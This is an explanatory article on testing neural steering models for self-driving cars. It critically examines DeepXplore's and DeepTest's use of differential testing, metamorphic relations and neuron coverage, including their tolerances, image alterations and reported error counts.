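# Testing neural steering models with metamorphic relations and neuron coverage

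## Steering networks and the problem of knowing when they are wrong

A steering network is a neural network that takes images from a camera mounted on a car and returns a steering angle. Engineers don't write the rule that connects the two. They record people driving, pair each video frame with the driver's steering angle at that moment, and train the network to produce angles close to the drivers'. The trained network can hold a lane on an ordinary road, but it can also steer wrongly. These errors are hard to detect because nearly all the images a car's camera could produce have no recorded correct angle to compare against.

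Software-testing researchers took up this problem in 2017. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searches for images on which several networks disagree. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) blurs, rotates or brightens recorded frames, or adds fog or rain, and checks whether the steering stays close to what it should be. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) uses a generative model, a network that makes new images, to produce images of snow and heavy rain. All three teams report thousands of cases of bad behaviour. Some of these cases could reflect real fragility, and some could come from the tests themselves. Telling the two apart starts with understanding what these networks are.

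### How a network learns to steer

Many of them are modelled on DAVE-2, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), it was unclear when the company began the work whether video paired with human steering commands held enough information to learn from. An earlier project, DAVE, had driven a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley, where it crashed about every 20 metres.

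Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues collected training data for DAVE-2 by putting three cameras behind a car's windscreen and reading the driver's steering from the car's internal data network (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving, mostly from New Jersey, by day and night, in clear weather, fog, snow and rain. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and included extra frames from curves so that the network would not favour driving straight.

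The trained network takes one image from the centre camera. A fixed first layer normalises the pixel values. Five convolutional layers follow, each of which slides small filters across its input to pick out local patterns such as edges; the first three use 5×5 filters and the last two 3×3. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to a single number. That makes nine layers, with about 250,000 adjustable weights. The output is 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres comes out as 0.02 and a straight road as zero. (The radius itself would be infinite on a straight road, which is why the team inverted it.)

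Training repeats one step many times. The network produces a command ŷ for an image, the program compares it with the desired command *y*, and a standard procedure called backpropagation shifts the weights so as to shrink the mean squared error over the *n* training images:

$$MSE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

Human drivers rarely let the car wander, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of returning to the middle of the lane. A network trained only on these recordings lets the car drift slowly off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images from the two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated views, and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

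### The networks that became test subjects

NVIDIA's paper supplied an architecture, but the data and most of the networks that testers later examined came from Udacity, an online education company that ran a public contest to predict steering angles from images. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, count 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames. The training frames come from five videos totaling about 28 minutes, and there are so many because three cameras were running. They describe direct sun, shadows, tight turns, a guardrail and traffic in the five videos, but mention no rain, fog or snow.

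The three "DAVE" networks in DeepXplore follow NVIDIA's architecture, one closely and two with changes. Pei and colleagues trained all three on the Udacity data, so a failure in one of them does not show that the network NVIDIA put on the road would fail too.

Udacity ranked entries by their root mean squared error (RMSE) relative to the human driver's angle. RMSE is the square root of the quantity above. Five entries recur in the testing papers.

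| Entry | What goes in | How it works | Tool that tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | Differences among three consecutive frames | Three convolutional networks, merged in a last layer | DeepTest |
| Chauffeur | The current frame and features from the previous 100 | A convolutional network feeding a recurrent one, which carries information from frame to frame | DeepTest, DeepRoad |
| Epoch | One frame | One convolutional network | DeepTest |
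| Autumn | Optical flow, the apparent motion between frames | One convolutional network | DeepRoad |
| Rwightman | Camera images | Details not public | DeepRoad |

Rambo finished second, Chauffeur third and Epoch sixth. Tian and colleagues chose these three because they all ran on Keras, the software library that DeepTest supported. No trained copy of Epoch was available, so they trained their own from its makers' instructions. Its error was 0.10, compared with the 0.08 reported for the original. *DeepRoad* (2018), the preprint of Zhang and colleagues' paper, uses Autumn and Rwightman, and treats Rwightman as a black box because only the trained model was public.

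The start-up comma.ai plays a smaller part in this work than its frequent mention suggests. Santana and Hotz (2016), in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, released 7.25 hours of the company's driving video with steering angles, but the model in their paper predicts future video frames and does not steer. DeepTest did not test a comma.ai network, though one of Rambo's three sub-networks copies the design of a comma.ai steering model. The other two are based on NVIDIA's.

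Rambo, Chauffeur and Autumn all use more than one frame, so each test input is a short sequence of frames. A tester who adds rain to only one of them also creates a sudden change between frames that real rain would not cause.

The error figures in this literature need some care because papers report different measures. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, give Rambo's final contest score as an RMSE of 0.056. Tian and colleagues list its reported error as a *mean squared* error of 0.06, which is very probably the same figure mislabelled. On the scale they describe, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, an RMSE of 0.06 is a typical error of 1.5 degrees, while an MSE of 0.06 would mean about 6 degrees. Pei and colleagues report one minus the MSE as "accuracy", and their three driving networks score between 99.91% and 99.96%. This formula gives high scores even to poor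 networks. Du and colleagues trained one network so badly that its RMSE of 0.19 was little better than answering zero for every image, and it would still score 96.4%.

All of these networks are prototypes from 2016 or close copies of them. Each maps a view of the road to one steering value and does not follow a route or control the brakes. Driving models in 2026 are far larger. They typically combine several cameras, often with other sensors, and plan a path or a whole manoeuvre instead of a single angle. The old networks are still useful for studying test methods because anyone can download them and their weaknesses are easy to expose, but a failure rate measured on Chauffeur can't be used to estimate the failure rate of a car on sale today.

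### The test oracle problem

Testing a program requires deciding whether each output is right. The test oracle is whatever is used to decide this, such as a person, a table of answers or a second program. Many programs have no practical oracle, which is known as the test oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a road network. A tester can easily check that the program returns a real path, but checking that no shorter one exists means solving the problem again.

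Steering is harder to check in one respect, because there may be no single right answer. The human driver's recorded angle serves as a rough oracle for recorded frames. Drivers don't always keep to the lane centre, so Bojarski and colleagues had to mark it by hand in their test videos. An image of a scene that nobody drove through has no recorded angle. Testers can't rely on a written specification either, because, as Tian and colleagues point out, a detailed one would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

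Chen and colleagues got around this problem by checking whether two outputs are consistent with each other, rather than whether one output is correct. In a network of two-way roads, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program returns 34 for one direction and a different length for the other, it has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the true distance. A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind, specifying how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way.

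The sine function gives the tidiest example. Whatever *x* is, sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*). If a program returns 1 for π/2, it must return −1 for −π/2. Zhang and colleagues write the general form as

$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))$$

where *p* is the program, *i* an input, *f*<sub>I</sub> the change to the input and *f*<sub>O</sub> the matching change to the output. For the sine rule both changes are a flip of sign. For a steering network, the usual relation is that the same road in rain needs the same steering: *f*<sub>I</sub> adds rain to the image and *f*<sub>O</sub> leaves the angle alone.

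The sine rule is a theorem, so any violation beyond rounding error is a bug, but the rain rule is a judgement about driving and holds only roughly. Two slightly different angles can both be safe, so testers allow the angle to change by some amount, the tolerance, before they count a violation. A violation may be a real error or a false positive, in which the steering was acceptable and the rule or the tolerance was too strict. Testers also can't assume that the original angle still applies if the added "rain" completely hides the lane markings or looks like nothing a camera could record.

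Passing such a test also doesn't prove that a program is correct. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), and a network that always steers straight ahead satisfies the rain rule, even though it would leave the road at the first bend.

Differential testing is another way to test without an oracle. The tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. In an example from Pei and colleagues, if one car turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. The method needs no rule about rain or light, but it requires more than one network and cannot detect a mistake that all of them share.

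### Recorded frames and closed loops

Either kind of comparison can run on recorded images in an offline test, where the network's output is saved to a results file and has no effect on the next image. The Udacity ranking was an offline test, and so are the main experiments in DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad. No car moves in these tests, so any crash those papers describe is inferred from a steering angle.

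In a closed-loop test, each steering command changes where the car is and therefore what the camera records next. NVIDIA's team ran one before letting DAVE-2 onto the road. Their simulator feeds the network a frame of recorded video, works out where the network's command would have taken the car, and warps the next frame to show the view from there. The warp treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees. When the simulated car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts one human intervention and puts the car back. Bojarski and colleagues charge six seconds for each intervention and compute

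$$autonomy = \left(1-\frac{\text{interventions}\times 6}{\text{elapsed seconds}}\right)\times 100\%$$

so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. On the road itself, a typical drive was autonomous about 98% of the time, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another.

Offline and closed-loop tests can disagree in either direction. Offline, every frame shows the car where the human driver had put it, so a small steady bias to one side has little effect on the score, but in a closed loop the same bias can carry the car out of its lane. A single badly wrong steering angle scores very poorly offline, but in a closed loop it may last only a thirtieth of a second (DAVE-2 ran at 30 frames a second) before the next frame corrects it.

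### Neuron coverage

An oracle tells a tester what to count as a failure. It gives no help in choosing which of the endless possible images to try, and for that Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is one small computing unit of the network, which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. A test image activates a neuron if that result exceeds a threshold *t*. The neuron coverage of a set of test images *T* is the share of all neurons *N* that at least one of the images activates:

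$$NCov(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ out(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

Suppose a network has eight neurons and a first image activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. A second image activates four of the same five and one new neuron. Six of the eight have then been active at least once, and coverage rises to 0.75. The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" images (∀) where it should have "for at least one" (∃). Read literally, it would count only the four neurons that both images activate and give 0.5, and coverage could never rise as a tester added images. The definition in words just above the formula makes the intended meaning clear.

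Neuron coverage depends on conventions that differ between papers, so 60% coverage may mean quite different things in two papers. Pei and colleagues use a threshold of 0 in their worked example. Tian and colleagues first scale each neuron's output by the outputs of its layer and then apply a threshold of 0.2. They average the grid of numbers that a convolutional filter produces into one number. In a recurrent network such as Chauffeur's, they count each neuron separately at every time step.

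Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes. Tests can't reveal a bug in a branch they never run, so programmers look for tests that reach unexecuted code, including branches that run only for one rare input. Code coverage doesn't help with neural networks, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every image. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tried, one random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. In their analogy, neurons correspond to program statements, and an inactive neuron corresponds to code that no test has run. Tian and colleagues assumed that a network behaves similarly on images with similar neuron coverage, so a tester could sample a few images from each such group instead of trying them all.

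## Finding errors through disagreement between networks

DeepXplore combines differential testing and neuron coverage in one automated search. The program starts from an image for which several networks give the same answer and alters it gradually until one of them gives a different answer. It also tries to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues call this whitebox testing because the program needs the networks' weights and internal values as well as their answers.

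They wrote the algorithm for classifiers, which are networks that choose among fixed categories and give each one a probability. They then applied it to three networks for each of five tasks: steering, handwritten digits, general photographs, and two kinds of malware detection. A steering angle is not a category, which is much of the reason the driving results are hard to interpret.

### The search, step by step

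Suppose three networks all classify a photograph as a car. The program then works as follows.

1. It takes the photograph as its seed image and records the category *c* on which the networks agree.
2. It picks one network at random, called *j* here. The search will try to change this network's answer and leave the other two alone.
3. It picks at random a neuron *n* that no test has yet activated.
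4. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower an objective, which is a single number that is high when the search is going well. The resulting list of values, one per pixel, is the gradient.
5. It modifies the gradient so that the new image will stay within limits that the tester has set.
6. It multiplies the modified gradient by a step size *s* and adds the result to the image.
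7. It runs all three networks on the new image. If network *j* now disagrees with the others, the program saves the image as a test, updates its record of activated neurons and moves to another seed. If not, it goes back to step 3.

Steps 4 to 6 are called gradient ascent. They use the same calculus as training a network, but they change the image instead of the weights.

The objective has three parts:

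$$obj(x)=\Big(\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\Big)+\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

*F*<sub>k</sub>(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* assigns to category *c* for image *x*, and *f*<sub>n</sub>(*x*) is the output of the inactive neuron. The part in brackets rises when network *j*'s probability for the original category falls while the other networks' probabilities stay high. For example, suppose all three networks start at 0.9 and λ₁ is 1. The bracket is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. An alteration that lowers network *j* to 0.3 and the other two to 0.8 raises the bracket to 1.3. An alteration that lowers all three to 0.3 reduces the bracket to 0.3, so this part of the objective does not favour making the image unrecognisable to every network.

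The weight λ₁ sets the importance of lowering network *j*'s confidence relative to keeping the other networks' confidence unchanged. The weight λ₂ sets the importance of activating the new neuron. Pei and colleagues included both goals because high coverage alone may expose few errors, and a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same flaw in slightly different images.

The program cycles through the seed images until its tests have activated enough neurons to reach a coverage target, then stops whether or not any errors remain. In a 2019 version of the paper, Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of local search can't guarantee that a network has no errors. That would require formal verification, a mathematical proof about the network. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) found that verification methods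 worked only on small networks or by approximation.

### What the program may do to an image

Without limits, gradient ascent would change every pixel separately and could produce patterns that no camera would record. Pei and colleagues therefore allow only three kinds of change.

**Lighting.** The program may only brighten or darken the whole image. It averages the gradient over all the pixels, then adds the same amount to every pixel if the average is positive, or subtracts it if the average is negative. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a step size of 10 shifts every pixel by 10 levels at each step.

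The program can change pixels only inside one small rectangle, which it can place anywhere in the image. This is meant to simulate an attacker who blocks part of the camera. But each pixel there can change by a different amount, so the result may be a patterned patch rather than a plain obstruction.

To simulate dirt on the lens, the program picks tiny squares at several positions and can only darken them. If the average gradient in a square would brighten it, the program leaves that square unchanged.

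The paper shows example pictures for all three, but its counts for driving come from lighting changes only.

None of these limits ensures a valid test image. Real changes in light also move shadows and alter colour and contrast. The paper sets no limit on total darkening, and if a frame is too dark to show the road, no steering angle is clearly wrong. Pei and colleagues accept in the 2019 version that their alterations cover only a small part of what happens to real images. They call realistic shadows an open problem, and note that rain and snow are hard to add because the program can't easily calculate gradients for them.

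### The driving results

Of the three DAVE networks, DAVE-orig copies NVIDIA's published design. DAVE-norminit leaves out the first batch-normalisation layer, which rescales values inside the network, and starts training from normalised random weights. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers and adds dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

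| Network | Neurons | Difference-inducing inputs from 2,000 seeds | Ratio to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 1,560 | 1,720 | 86% |
| DAVE-norminit | 1,560 | 1,866 | 93% |
| DAVE-dropout | 844 | 1,930 | 97% |

A "difference-inducing input" is an altered image on which the networks disagree. For these runs, λ₁ was 1, λ₂ was 0.1 and the step size was 10. The program took about half a second on a laptop to find its first such image.

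DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage in 11.7, 12.3 and 9.8 seconds for the three networks, starting from only 12 seeds. These figures exclude the fully connected layers, the part of the network closest to the steering decision, because Pei and colleagues found some neurons there very hard to activate.

Pei and colleagues varied the step size from 0.01 to 100, but the average time to the first driving disagreement stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds. For general photographs, the time fell from 9.3 seconds at the smallest step to 1.06 seconds at a step of 10. If making the steering networks disagree took a large change in brightness, steps thousands of times smaller should have made the search much slower. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy. A likely explanation is that the networks already disagreed, or very nearly did, on some of the seed images, so the search barely had to change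 them.

The paper doesn't report how often the three networks disagreed on unaltered frames, or how often a random change in brightness would have made them disagree, so it's hard to tell how much the search contributed. It also doesn't report how many of the 5,516 driving images show a genuine steering error.

Pei and colleagues warn against judging such tests by how many there are. Slightly changing one difference-inducing image can produce many more, all with the same underlying cause.

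### Does the coverage term produce more varied tests?

The coverage term is meant to prevent this kind of repetition, but the evidence that it does comes from handwritten digits rather than driving. In each of three trials, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 seeds from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, once with the coverage term off (λ₂ = 0) and once with it on (λ₂ = 1).

| Run | Average diversity, off → on | Neuron coverage, off → on | Differences found, off → on |
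|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

Diversity rose in every run, by 19%, 30% and 7%, and the number of differences fell by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider the added variety worth having fewer tests.

Their measure of diversity doesn't support that conclusion very well. For each generated image, they summed the absolute pixel differences from its seed, then averaged these sums across images. This measures how far the tests moved from their seeds, not how much they differ from each other, so a hundred digits all darkened by the same large amount would score very high. According to the paper, every numerical experiment on images used only lighting changes, so higher "diversity" here mostly means that the program changed the brightness more.

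The gains are also no larger than the variation between runs. Without the coverage term, the score ranged from 170.8 to 237.9, and the third run with the term scored lower than the second run without it.

A separate experiment gives some support to the idea behind the term. Pei and colleagues passed 200 pairs of digit images through LeNet-5, a small digit classifier with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and images of different digits shared 46. So the set of active neurons reflects what the image shows, at least for digits. This does not establish that a newly activated neuron in a steering network corresponds to a new driving situation, let alone a new failure. Other researchers have since tested the link to failures directly.

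### When do two steering angles disagree?

The published algorithm saves an image if the networks' answers are unequal. This works for categories, but two steering networks almost never return exactly the same number, so applied literally, this rule would count nearly every unaltered frame as a disagreement. A test on angles needs a minimum difference to count as a disagreement, which the paper doesn't give. It also doesn't explain what replaces the class probability in the objective. The obvious choice is the steering value itself, in which case the search would raise it for two networks and lower it for the third.

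A tester could reasonably use any of several rules to decide whether two networks' steering angles disagree. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, by Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, uses a threshold to sort steering angles into left, straight and right, which turns steering into a classification problem. A tester could also ignore direction and check only whether two angles differ by more than some tolerance.

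These rules can give opposite results. A rule based only on direction finds a conflict when one network steers half a degree left and another half a degree right, although both cars would probably drive on without trouble. It finds no conflict when one network steers 3 degrees left and another 20 degrees left, although at least one of the cars is likely to leave its lane.

The meaning of the count also depends on the size of the tolerance. On ordinary test frames, the accuracies in the paper correspond to typical errors of 0.02 to 0.03 on the dataset's steering scale. If the tolerance was close to that, the 5,516 differences would mostly reflect the networks' normal scatter. They would be far more worrying if it was much larger. Without the rule, we can't treat the count as a number of dangerous errors.

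### From disagreement to error

For digits, disagreement between networks is strong evidence of an error. If an image clearly shows a single digit and one network classifies it as a 4 and another as a 9, at least one of them is wrong. The advantage over a metamorphic relation is that this check requires no assumption about what the alteration did to the image.

Disagreement between steering networks is much less certain to reveal an error, because several angles may be acceptable at once. A driver could pass an obstacle on either side, and on a wide straight road a small correction in either direction does no harm. Networks can disagree in such cases without any of them making an error.

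Even when one network must be wrong, the tester still has to work out which. Pei and colleagues assume that the majority is more likely to be right, and they use majority votes to label generated images automatically when they retrain their digit classifiers. A simple calculation shows how weak this assumption can be. Suppose three networks choose between left and right, only one choice is correct, and each network is independently right with probability *p*. A two-to-one split in which the majority is right has probability 3*p*²(1−*p*), and one in which the majority is wrong has probability 3*p*(1−*p*)². Given that a split has occurred, the probability that the majority is right is

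$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p)+3p(1-p)^2}=p$$

When three networks split two to one, the majority is no more reliable than a single network. Majority voting helps when unanimous cases are counted too, but differential testing discards those. The relevant *p* is also the accuracy on images that the program has altered to cause errors, which may be much lower than the accuracy on ordinary frames. If it falls to 0.5, the majority in a split is right only half the time.

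The calculation assumes that the networks make their mistakes independently. If two of them tend to fail on the same images, the majority is wrong even more often than calculated, and when all three fail together the test finds nothing. Pei and colleagues think shared mistakes are unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks separately. But their own steering networks all derive from one NVIDIA design and learned from the same Udacity recordings. If those recordings contain too few examples of some road condition, all three networks may mishandle it in the same way.

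A disagreement between networks can reveal more when the tester knows which one to trust, as one of the paper's digit experiments shows. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on clean data and another on data in which they had relabelled 30% of the 9s as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classified as 9 and the corrupted one as 1, then searched for the training images most similar to these. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. Someone testing three steering networks usually has no such trusted reference.

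Fridman (2019), in *Arguing Machines*, uses disagreement between networks without needing to know which is right. In his driving application, an end-to-end neural network runs alongside Tesla's Autopilot, and the system alerts the driver if their steering outputs differ by more than a fixed threshold. A lower threshold means more alerts and fewer missed errors. Using disagreement to prompt a person to check seems sounder than treating it as proof that a particular network is wrong.

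### Networks that are nearly the same

Differential testing also needs networks that differ enough to disagree. Pei and colleagues measured how much they must differ, again on digits. They trained a small classifier, LeNet-1, on 60,000 images for ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They also trained variants that each differed from it in one respect, and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find the first disagreement with the original, averaged over 100 seeds.

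| What differed | Size of the difference | Average steps to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | 1 / 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 | none within 1,000 / 616 / 504 / 257 |
| Filters per convolutional layer | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 70 / 54 / 33 / 19 |
| Training epochs | 5 / 10 / 20 / 40 | 454 / 434 / 349 / 210 |

The search failed only when the training sets differed by a single image. This shows how sensitive the method is, as Pei and colleagues say, but it also makes disagreement weaker evidence of error. One extra filter per layer is a minor design choice, yet 70 steps were enough to make the two networks disagree. A classifier has boundaries where its answer changes, and two separately trained classifiers will rarely put them in the same place. DeepXplore moves the image into the gap between the boundaries. The number of steps this takes depends on how differently the networks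 were built and trained, and it can be small even if both are good.

Near-identical systems are common because developers keep updating their software. Disagreement is also easier to interpret when testing an update, since the developer mainly wants to know what the update changed. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) built CoCoMagic to test such updates and used it to compare versions of InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. These closed-loop tests cover a whole driving system, which goes well beyond comparing steering angles on single frames.

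Yousefizadeh and colleagues argue that differential testing can't solve the oracle problem alone, because a difference in behaviour doesn't show whether safety has suffered, so they add metamorphic relations. CoCoMagic alters a driving scenario, for example by adding a pedestrian or changing the weather, and measures how badly each version of the system violates the relation. It looks for cases where the size of the violation differs most between versions. If the old version violates a relation by 2 units and the new one by 9, the case scores higher than one where both violate it by 9.

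CoCoMagic uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates, combines them and makes random changes. One population consists of scenarios and the other of changes to apply to them, and each candidate is scored by pairing it with candidates from the other population. To keep the tests realistic, CoCoMagic starts from scenarios based on recorded operation and penalises those that differ greatly from it. Another program, RuleFit, then produces if-then rules that an engineer can read, summarising the conditions under which the versions differ.

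In the InterFuser experiments, CoCoMagic found more distinct, severe differences than the simpler search methods that Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared it with. Like DeepXplore, it can miss shared flaws, because a flaw that is equally bad in both versions adds nothing to the score. It uses the metamorphic relation, rather than a majority as in DeepXplore, to decide which system is at fault, so its results depend on how accurately the relation describes the way the driving should respond to the change.

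## Altered images and a tolerance on the steering angle

DeepTest, unlike DeepXplore, needs only one network. Tian and colleagues alter a recorded frame in a way that should leave the correct steering unchanged, then check the network's new angle against a rule. They have to decide which alterations leave the correct steering unchanged and how far the angle may be off before a test counts as failed. Both decisions greatly affect how many errors they report.

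### The nine alterations

Tian and colleagues chose alterations that imitate what happens to a real camera or its surroundings, such as lens distortion, a change of viewpoint or bad weather.

| Alteration | What it does to the image | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds the same amount to every pixel | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel by the same factor | 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
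| Translation | Shifts the whole image sideways and vertically | 10 to 100 pixels each way, in steps of 10 |
| Scaling | Enlarges the image | 1.5 to 6 times, in steps of 0.5 |
| Horizontal shear | Slides each row sideways in proportion to its height in the image | −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | Turns the image | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
| Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours | Averaging, Gaussian, median and bilateral filters, mostly 3 to 7 pixels wide |
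| Fog | Combines several Photoshop filters | No range given |
| Rain | Combines several Photoshop filters | No range given |

Each alteration except fog and rain has ten settings, which gives 70 altered versions of each frame. The ranges are wide. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a contrast factor of 3 turns every pixel above 85 white, and a shear of 1.0 makes vertical lines lean by 45 degrees. But none of the brightness or contrast settings makes the picture darker, so these tests don't cover dusk or night.

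### From equal angles to a tolerance

The simplest metamorphic relation would require exactly the same steering angle before and after altering the image, so a shift from 2.00 to 2.01 degrees would count as an error. Tian and colleagues wanted a tolerance that would avoid such false positives without missing many real errors.

Their solution is to base the tolerance on the errors that the network already makes on ordinary frames:

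$$(\hat{\theta}_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,MSE_{orig}$$

Here θ̂<sub>i</sub> is the human driver's recorded angle for frame *i*, θ<sub>ti</sub> is the network's angle for the altered frame, and MSE<sub>orig</sub> is the network's mean squared error over the original frames. The tester chooses λ. At λ = 5, an altered frame passes if the network's squared error on it is at most five times the average on the original frames.

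Tian and colleagues call this a metamorphic relation, but unlike the sine rule, it requires knowing a correct answer. It compares the network's angle for the altered frame with a human label, on the assumption that the label still applies after the alteration. It doesn't use the network's angle for the original frame. DeepTest can therefore only test altered versions of frames that somebody has recorded while driving.

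The rule can also give odd results. Suppose the tolerance is 3.4 degrees. If a network steers 5 degrees away from the human both before and after the tester adds rain, the rainy frame counts as a violation, although the rain changed nothing. If the network steers 3 degrees to the left of the human without rain and 3 degrees to the right with it, the frame passes, although the network's steering angle changed by 6 degrees.

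Frames that the networks already got wrong probably don't explain most of the violations. Tian and colleagues report an average error of 0.41 for the altered images that broke the relation and 0.035 for their originals. The 0.41 is bound to be high, because they selected those images for their large errors, but the low error on the originals shows that the networks usually steered well until the image changed.

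### The tolerance in degrees

Tian and colleagues scale steering so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, and they list an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur. Putting these numbers into the relation with λ = 5 gives

$$25\times\sqrt{5\times0.06}\approx13.7\text{ degrees}$$

So an altered frame would pass with steering up to 13.7 degrees away from the human's, more than half of the 25-degree maximum.

However, like the figure for Rambo, this 0.06 is very probably a mislabelled RMSE. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues list the same 0.06 for Chauffeur as an RMSE, and they got 0.06 again when they ran the network themselves. An MSE of 0.06 would also mean an RMSE of 0.245, which is worse than the 0.19 of Du and colleagues' failed network and hardly plausible for the third-placed entry in the contest.

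If the RMSE is 0.06, the MSE is 0.06² = 0.0036, and the tolerance becomes

$$25\times\sqrt{5\times0.0036}\approx3.4\text{ degrees}$$

The paper doesn't show which number the program used. If the program calculated the mean squared error correctly, the tolerance was 3.4 degrees and only the printed label is wrong. If it used 0.06 as printed, the tolerance was 13.7 degrees.

Tian and colleagues define the steering angle as the angle of the front wheels relative to the car's heading. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles follows a circle with a radius of about 48 metres at 3.4 degrees and about 11 metres at 13.7 degrees. If the car should be going straight but holds that angle for ten metres, it ends up about one metre to the side at 3.4 degrees and about four metres to the side at 13.7 degrees. With the wide tolerance, every violation would be a very serious steering error, but DeepTest would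 have passed many dangerous errors. With the narrow tolerance, the violations include errors that the car might easily correct on the next frame. The violation count alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the errors were.

The tolerance also differs between networks, because each has its own MSE<sub>orig</sub>, and it is larger for less accurate networks. If the errors that Tian and colleagues measured are RMSEs, λ = 5 allows 2.8 degrees for Rambo, 3.4 for Chauffeur and 5.6 for Epoch. If all three steer 4 degrees away from the human on the same foggy frame, Rambo and Chauffeur fail and Epoch passes.

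### The second filter

Tian and colleagues realised that some alterations change the correct steering. They give the example of an image rotated by 30 degrees, for which nobody can define the right answer without looking at the contents. They therefore apply a second rule to each alteration at each setting:

$$|MSE_{(trans,param)}-MSE_{org}|\le\varepsilon$$

The first term is the network's average error over all the images altered in that way. If it differs from the average error on the originals by more than ε, DeepTest discards the setting, along with every violation it produced. Suppose the average error is 0.06 on the originals, 0.07 after a rotation of 3 degrees and 0.20 after a rotation of 30 degrees. With ε = 0.03, DeepTest keeps the 3-degree rotation and counts its violations, but discards all the images rotated by 30 degrees.

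The filter does remove many unfair tests. But a large average error can mean either that the correct steering changed, or that it stayed the same and the network failed on most of the images. If extra brightness makes a network steer wrongly almost everywhere, the filter discards that setting too, even though the correct steering is the same and the failures are real. So the filter tends to remove the alterations that hurt a network most.

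Tian and colleagues don't apply the filter to images with fog or rain, or to images from their guided search, which combines several alterations to activate more neurons. They argue that fog and rain shouldn't change the steering, and that the filter can't isolate the effect of one alteration among several. Without the filter, the counts for these images aren't comparable with those for simple alterations. Epoch's average error rose from 0.10 to 0.18 in fog, for example, so with ε = 0.03 the filter would have removed all of Epoch's fog images.

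### Where the 6,339 violations come from

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reports 6,339 erroneous behaviours across the three networks.

| Images | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, blur | 131 | 71 | 26 | 228 |
| Translation, scaling, shear, rotation | 21 | 58 | 23 | 102 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
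| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |
| False positives found by hand | 26 | 14 | 90 | 130 |

The paper's text gives 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog, but its breakdown by network shows that the two figures are swapped. Tian's doctoral thesis, *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (2021), includes the DeepTest work and repeats the swap. The paper's text also gives 821 for guided search, where both tables give 820.

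Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 of the 6,339 images, or 65%. These probably don't represent thousands of separate faults, because they all come from one network reacting to one kind of effect, on frames that may be only a fraction of a second apart. Pei and colleagues' warning about counting many variants of the same failure also applies here.

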